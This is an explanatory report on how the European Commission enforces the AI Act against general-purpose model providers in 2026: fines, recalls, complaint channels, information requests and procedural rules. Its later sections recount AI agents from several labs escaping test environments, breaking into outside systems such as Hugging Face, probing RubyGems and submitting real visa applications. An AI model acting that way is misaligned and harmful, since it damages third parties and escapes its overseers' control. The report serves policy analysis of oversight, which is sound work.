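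Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". On paper, the harshest measure is therefore easier to impose than a milder one, although a court would probably expect the Commission to try the milder one first. A recall would work much better for a model that runs on the provider's own servers than for one that people have already downloaded.

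The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before any of these steps. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can offer remedies to avoid a formal finding that it broke the rules. The option exists only for systemic risks, so a dispute about copyright or documentation could not end this way.

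The European Commission's last power is to fine providers that have intentionally or negligently broken the rules. Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies whether a provider breaches a duty, refuses a required measure, denies access to a model or answers a request badly. A company that conceals a worrying test result therefore risks the same maximum fine as one that never ran the test.

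Christoph puts 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission's €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act in 2026 was about a tenth of that amount. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a first fine under the AI Act would probably be far below the maximum. For companies with a turnover of less than €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up with sales of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of its sales.

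The Commission has less leverage over a company that simply delays. If Google delayed an investigation into its Gemini chatbot, which is an AI system, the Commission could charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, a maximum of at least €41 million a day. For model providers, Article 101 mentions periodic payments but sets no rate and does not expressly allow the Commission to impose them.

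### A year of informal talks

In the year before its powers began, the Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, informal talks in which it checks a provider's practices. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a statement on the European Commission's AI Act help site, says that the Office had received information from the providers of the most advanced models and worked with them on how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of these providers had signed the Code of Practice, so the two sides had a common text to discuss.

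The Commission called the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and wrote that, in one important way, "nothing changes in August". The Office would continue the talks and perhaps intensify them. If they were not enough, it would use its formal powers.

An informal conversation with a company takes less staff time than an enforcement case, and the company's engineers are likely to speak more openly if a careless answer cannot lead to a fine. But a company can use these talks to delay a change it does not want to make. The Commission's statement does not give the number of dialogues or an example of a practice that a company changed because of one, so outsiders cannot judge how well the first year worked.

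### New channels for complaints

The Office has also opened three channels through which others can report problems, and it promises to treat the reports confidentially. The European Commission describes them as follows:

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made its model |
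| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider | Providers of AI systems or of general-purpose AI models |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | The provider of that model |

The Whistleblower Tool resembles what the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for. It could be the most useful of the three for supervising advanced models, because employees can see what a company leaves out of its reports.

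The table does not include authors and publishers, although they are the main beneficiaries of the copyright duties. An author who thinks that a developer has not published a proper training-data summary can write to the Office but has no dedicated channel, because the author neither works for the developer nor is its customer, and the Complaint Tool covers systems, not models.

The channel for downstream providers has a different weakness, because a company that builds its product on a model depends on the model's developer and may hesitate to complain. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. But under the procedural rules for models, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a case accepts that the accused company may get access to them, with business secrets protected.

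### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed them two days later in an interview with Euractiv. The requests covered safety and copyright.

Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Virkkunen said the main concern was to stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access the companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The Code's safety chapter covers all of these subjects.

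The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none. A missing summary is not necessarily a breach, because a company whose models all came out before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to publish one.

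It is not clear how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv links the figure of more than 30 to copyright, but a spokesman quoted by MLex used it for requests about safety, security and training together. The spokesman said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The difference may arise because, according to Mätzler, there was a general set of questions, and the Office added others on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

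Virkkunen also said that some leading developers received no request because the Office had been in close dialogue with them for months. This fits the Commission's statement that formal powers come second, and it gives companies a reason to cooperate early. In May, Christoph had instead recommended asking every signatory of the Code to show how it met its commitments, which he thought would reveal gaps before they became accepted practice. The Office may already have this information from its talks, but only the companies that received a letter have had to answer under threat of a fine.

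Even that threat was mild at first. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law. Under that law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for leaving it unanswered, and the Commission can follow up with a binding decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission can fine a company for not answering only after sending a second request. The Act itself is stricter. Article 91 obliges providers to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request. The Commission thus seems to have given companies a second chance that the law does not require.

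On 1 September the Commission confirmed the requests again. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, described them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the break-ins by their AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August questions covered the same subjects, so she may have been talking about the same letters.

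### Rules for the next steps

If the answers are poor, the Office can evaluate the model or open proceedings that may end in a fine. The rules for both are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Office's powers did. The law firm CMS had advised model providers to comment on the draft during the consultation in spring 2026.

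The Commission can demand the model's parameters, access to the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it works. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Anthropic voluntarily gave similar access to six employees of the evaluator METR in October. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing, so that the company cannot watch the test and prepare its defence.

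Finding testers may be harder. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the few specialists who can test the most advanced models gained their experience by working with the companies that make them. The Commission can choose experts through a public call or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Providers can object that an expert is not independent.

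In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so if the model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider appears to have broken the law. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted its regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A company that received such an order would probably argue in court that the Commission had given itself a new power.

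Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can then see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance can read the full file, and they may not pass on what they read. This protects competitors, whose confidential test results might be among the evidence, but it prevents the company's own engineers from checking all of it.

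The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach the period starts only when the breach ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If Varde, the fictional company from the earlier examples, gives the Office a misleading answer in October 2027, the Commission can fine it until October 2032. If the Office sends a further request about the matter in October 2030, the limit moves to October 2035, and no later step can extend it beyond October 2037 unless a court case suspends the period. The technical compliance dialogues are not among the steps named in the regulation, so the period could in principle expire if the Office relied on them alone.

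In October 2026 the Commission published a draft of a second set of rules, for the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under the Office's supervision. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft covers access to the file, business secrets and time limits for fines. Like the rules for models, it sets a five-year period and a ten-year cap, but it lists six steps that restart the period instead of four. The Commission accepted comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. Cases about models do not have to wait for the new rules, but a company that makes both a model and a chatbot could eventually face two parallel procedures.

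### What the Commission had not done by December

Four months after its powers began, the Commission had publicly used only the first of them.

| Step | What the law requires first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A stated purpose and legal basis | First requests sent on 24 August, with more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Evaluation of a model | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | None announced |
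| Order to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raises serious concern | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | That the step is necessary and appropriate | None announced |
| Interim measures | Urgency and an apparent breach | None announced |
| Fine | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | No proceedings or fines announced |

There is firmer evidence about fines than about evaluations. Articles 91 to 93 do not require the Commission to announce what it asks of a company, so the Office could be testing a model without the public knowing. In a letter published in November, campaign groups were still urging the EU to move from information requests to evaluations and fines.

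The Commission's public language has been stronger than its actions. On 11 September, less than three weeks after the first requests, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

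### Caution or delay

Four months is a short time for a regulator with a new law. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission also needed some months to open its first case, against X. It later opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, and fined none of them in the first year. The AI Office would be about as fast if it opened its first case around the turn of the year. The opening period that Chloé Touzet considered decisive ends by early February 2027.

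Christoph thinks the early platform cases worked even without fines, because companies that had treated compliance as a formality changed their approach when they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing its findings. He offers no data, but this is plausible. The effect depends on publicity, however, and the AI Office has kept most of its work private. The Commission did not name the recipients of the August letters, so other developers have learned little about which practices it considers unacceptable.

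The campaigners' letter, which Uuk summarises, comes from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that systemic risk changed fundamentally in 2026, as new models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems attacked European IT systems. They want the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market.

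The Commission has good reasons to wait before imposing fines. It must prove intent or negligence, and no court has yet decided what "state of the art" testing means in the Act. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, and a defeat in the first case would encourage companies that doubt the rules. Requests sent in late August also left little time to collect answers, ask about gaps and prepare a case by December.

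These reasons do not justify delaying evaluations. An evaluation establishes facts without accusing the company of a breach, and the Office can start one to investigate a systemic risk before it has finished questioning the company. The rules on access have been in force since August, and the Commission can appoint panel members as testers without a public call. It also cannot order a developer to reduce a systemic risk until it has evaluated the model. The small size of the safety unit is a more convincing explanation, since testing a leading model with full access would occupy many of its specialists. But that is a reason to evaluate one model soon and the others later. Unless the Office is already testing a model in private, the lack of evaluations looks more like delay than caution.

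Relations with the United States may be another reason for restraint. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) said in August that the new powers could worsen an already tense relationship involving major American companies. President Trump had already threatened the EU over the Google fine, and a fine near the AI Act's maximum would be about ten times as large.

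The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, in the hope that the midterm elections had weakened Trump. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with the new Congress. A large fine for an American developer that winter would also come at an awkward time, in the middle of that effort.

No public evidence shows that American pressure has held back a particular case. The Commission fined Google despite the risk of retaliation, and it did not pause the Act when the US Mission asked it to in 2025. It has sent its requests to companies on three continents, which makes it harder to portray enforcement as a campaign against American firms. Still, most of the leading developers are American, so the first serious case will probably involve one of them.

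An evaluation would be easier to defend in Washington than a fine. The company would pay only for the work of providing access, and several American developers have already promised the White House something similar.

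## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

The Commission's first formal case about a model will probably concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each disclosed that this happened during a test, and none of them intended the model to access a real target.

### The incidents in order

The earliest incident took place in May, when OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. It became public on 11 September, when independent security researchers wrote that the agents had tried, among other things, to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports both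 accounts.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (Bastians and Herbosch 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). OpenAI disclosed the break-in the same month. It also published a technical report and let an outside evaluator, METR, investigate, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA.

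On 31 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, treating them as part of the exercise (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Fischer and Presta add that an outside lab was running the test, and that Google made the disclosure nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

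Other cases were less serious or happened outside Europe. OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Another OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, did so through a general public inbox, and later apologised. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had been filling in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The State Department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

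| Case | When | How the public learned of it | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | Independent researchers, 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | OpenAI, July | An incident report |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Disclosed 31 July | Anthropic | Documents that Anthropic supplied voluntarily |
| OpenAI and the Graz wiki | Disclosed 5 September | OpenAI | Accounts conflict |
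| Google and three companies | About two months before disclosure | Google, 18 September, after a press enquiry | Not publicly known |

### What the AI Office knew, and when

The Commission has said the companies informed it before publishing anything. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament, has said the EU learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI told the Office in confidence and the Office did not tell Parliament.

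There is good evidence that OpenAI notified the Office about Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch write that it did, and so does *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The date is harder to establish. Cornelißen reports that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked in September about an incident report from OpenAI, would not say when it had arrived. The Commission's phrase "before publication" does not help much either. It would cover a company that knew of a break-in for a month and told the regulator the evening before its blog post, which is hardly "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

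Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report on the Graz wiki. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had. Euractiv reported eleven days later that OpenAI had not. The Commission may have been referring to the Hugging Face report when it spoke to Reuters, but that is a guess. Cornelißen also cites a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming the incident.

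The RubyGems case is clearer. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report. As Euractiv gives it, the statement leaves open whether the Act required a report, although Soares describes it as an admission that OpenAI failed to submit a required one.

GovAI notes that people outside these companies learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules at the time. The EU's rules do not require the Office to publish the reports it receives, so a company may have reported an incident without the public knowing. But in the RubyGems case, the Office received no formal report even after the researchers had published theirs.

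### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires reports only of serious incidents. The Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines these as incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition requires only a loose causal link, but the results it covers are severe. It also governs accidents with high-risk AI systems, where it makes sense to wait for harm before requiring a report, but it is poorly suited to break-ins. If an agent escaped from a test, entered a hospital's network, looked around and left, none of the four results would have occurred. Yet the developer would have learned that it could not contain the model, which is what a regulator concerned with loss of control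 would most want to know.

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this. It is unclear, for example, whether a compromised server counts as harmed property, or how much damage is "serious". The Commission has since published a standard reporting template for models, but a commentary in Tech Policy Press notes that the criteria for a serious incident remain partly unspecified.

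The Commission tried to close the main gap in July 2025 with guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

### The Code's deadlines

The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, but the Code of Practice does. Under Commitment 9 of its safety chapter, signatories must track, document and report serious incidents and then correct what went wrong. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, stresses that these duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. The deadline for the first report depends on what happened and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

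| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the damage, even without proof. It must update the Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. It must also analyse the root cause and describe any connected patterns, such as near misses.

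The second row matches none of the four results listed in the Act. The Code and the Commission's guidelines both add cybersecurity breaches to that list, so signatories have accepted a wider duty to report than the Act's definition alone imposes.

American rules cover less, but their deadlines are not always longer. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours, using much the same definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta judge that no known breakout has clearly met that definition, and Californian officials said that the Hugging Face case did not reach their state's threshold.

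### Applying the rules to Hugging Face and RubyGems

The Hugging Face case is fairly simple under the Code. OpenAI had signed the safety chapter, and its models had compromised part of another company's infrastructure, which was a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. The first report was due five days after OpenAI knew or reasonably suspected that its models were responsible. The dates when OpenAI found out and when the Office received the report are not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

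The case is harder to make under the Act alone. Nobody died or fell ill. A disruption of critical infrastructure would have to be irreversible, and nothing published about the break-in suggests that. If the models reached personal data, the break-in may have involved a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks did not expose such data. The break-in could also count as serious harm to property, but only if a court treated compromised systems, or the cost of cleaning them up, as property damage.

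Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a training company, doubts that even this one was reportable. Fischer and Presta consider the question open. The disagreement has little practical effect in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI reported, but it matters a great deal for a company outside the Code. Meta could adopt the narrow reading of the definition, not report a similar break-in, and argue in court that it had broken no law.

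The RubyGems case is different because, on the available facts, OpenAI probably had no duty to report it unless its agents actually got in. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents used a public registry in the ordinary way and there was no incident. If the researchers are right, the agents tried to exploit a flaw, but a failed attempt leads to none of the Act's four results, and it is doubtful that the Code would treat it as a serious breach. If the agents did get in, a five-day deadline counted from the researchers' publication ended on 16 September, and there was still no formal report on 18 September.

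Under the Code, a report should describe connected near misses, so an attempt on RubyGems in May arguably belonged in the reports about Hugging Face two months later. This argument holds only if OpenAI had noticed the attempt by then, and OpenAI maintains that it could not confirm an attempt.

Euractiv infers from the record that OpenAI interprets its reporting duty narrowly, reporting its most serious known incident and leaving out lesser ones. This is a legitimate reading of an unclear law, but it lets the company alone decide whether an event is serious, usually from logs that only it can see. In this case, the Office's main check on that decision was a group of outside researchers. A duty to report attempts as well as successful break-ins would remove most of the company's discretion, but it would also give the Office's small safety unit many more reports to read.

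In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for faster reporting. The Commission had already urged developers to take incident reports seriously. Regnier said the reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

Whether the Office can punish a late or missing report also depends on when the breach happened. The Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August 2026, so if OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was a few days late in July, the company could object to a fine as retroactive. If the RubyGems incident was reportable, the failure to report it continued after that date, so the Commission would have a better argument for a fine.

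### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

All this assumes that the Act applied to the models when they broke out. The Commission says it did, and told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. This position follows the Commission's guidelines and has some support in Articles 52 and 55, which extend to a model's development.

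Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. How the Office's powers apply to unreleased models is therefore a complex question, and he sees no clear consensus on the answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have also argued that the research exclusion in Article 2 puts testing accidents outside the regulator's powers.

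The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the more natural reading is that these incidents were not such testing. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes something a company does deliberately. OpenAI planned a test in a closed environment, and its models left it. A court could still decide that the exception applies because the models ended up outside that environment.

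The exclusion also covers only activity before release, so it does not apply when a company tests a model that customers in the EU can already use. The Commission would not comment in September on which model versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether each incident involved a model already released there.

The Commission has the better argument when a developer later releases the model, because a duty to assess the risks of development would be of little use if it began only after development ended. Critics can reply that the duty is a condition of selling a model, so a company must be able to show on the day of release that it dealt with the risks of building it, but has no obligation before then. That reading is coherent, but it would let a company lose control of a model in spring, release it in autumn and be answerable only for its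 paperwork. No court has yet ruled on which reading is correct.

### Models that never leave the company

The Commission's argument is weakest for a model that its developer never sells. This had become a practical question by November 2026, when Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

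Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. The Commission's guidelines support her, because they cover internal use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The table applies both readings to three models from Varde, the fictional company from earlier examples. In each case, an agent breaks into a French company's network in June 2027 while Varde is testing the model.

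| Varde's model | Commission's reading | Product-law reading |
|---|---|---|
| Varde releases it in September 2027 | Duties already applied in June | Duties begin in September |
| Varde never releases it, but it runs a service that Varde sells in the EU | Duties apply, because the internal use is essential to the service | Duties apply if a court accepts that this is a form of placing on the market |
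| Varde never releases it and uses it only to research the next model | Unclear | No duties |

The last row is unclear even on the Commission's reading. Taken literally, the Commission's statement covers every large model from the first day of training. But the duties fall on providers, and Varde has not placed this model on the market. Under the guidelines, the duties would still apply to Varde's research model if its use affected people's rights. A break-in that exposed the personal data of the French company's customers would certainly affect their rights, though it is a stretch to describe an accidental break-in as a use of the model.

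Many internal models will belong in the second row, because developers will want their very capable models to help with the products they sell. No one has yet tested how much help makes a model "essential". If a model writes a third of a chatbot's code, the chatbot could not have launched on schedule without it, but customers never interact with the model itself.

On the product-law reading, a company that judged its model too dangerous to release would have fewer duties than one that released a safer model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers it very dangerous (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). A developer that followed this advice but kept using the model in-house could place it outside her office's authority without reducing the risk of another breakout.

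The Code partly fills this gap, because its safety chapter covers development and internal use. But signatories can withdraw, and the Code cannot create jurisdiction that the law does not give.

### The Commission's follow-up

Regnier warned on 11 September, the day the researchers published the RubyGems story, that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He also said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, Cornelißen writes.

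A recall would do little about an accident in testing, since a company cannot recall a model it has not released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and now uses another. He thought the Office should look instead at whether OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping their promises under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. It could also spell out what it might require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem. This would address the cause of the breakouts more directly than any measure aimed at sales.

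The EU has resisted calls for new rules. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss it, but a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models and AI that helps improve itself, according to the European Commission. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the Commission's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Within days she said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information and that several Chinese companies had received binding ones.

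Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's inquiry into the two companies as an investigation, but the Commission itself has spoken only of requests. Its follow-up questions in November, which Uuk summarises, asked:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
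- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first question shows that four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the regulator still had to ask the companies for a count. The last question also matters for the Code, because several of the Code's safeguards assume that a developer can follow what its model is doing.

The Act gives no right to compensation to the organisations whose systems the agents entered, and its fines go to the EU budget. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Benifei the gap the Commission left when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Gori points to the Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will, and asks whether AI developers should be able to avoid liability by saying they did not want the accident. American law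 on computer intrusion offers victims little more, because it requires proof that someone meant to gain access.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

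A case based on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks would avoid the argument about what a serious incident is, because that duty applies whether or not harm has occurred. The case would instead depend on whether the research exclusion covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. The companies could argue that it does, but both signed a safety chapter that covers development, and the Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine.
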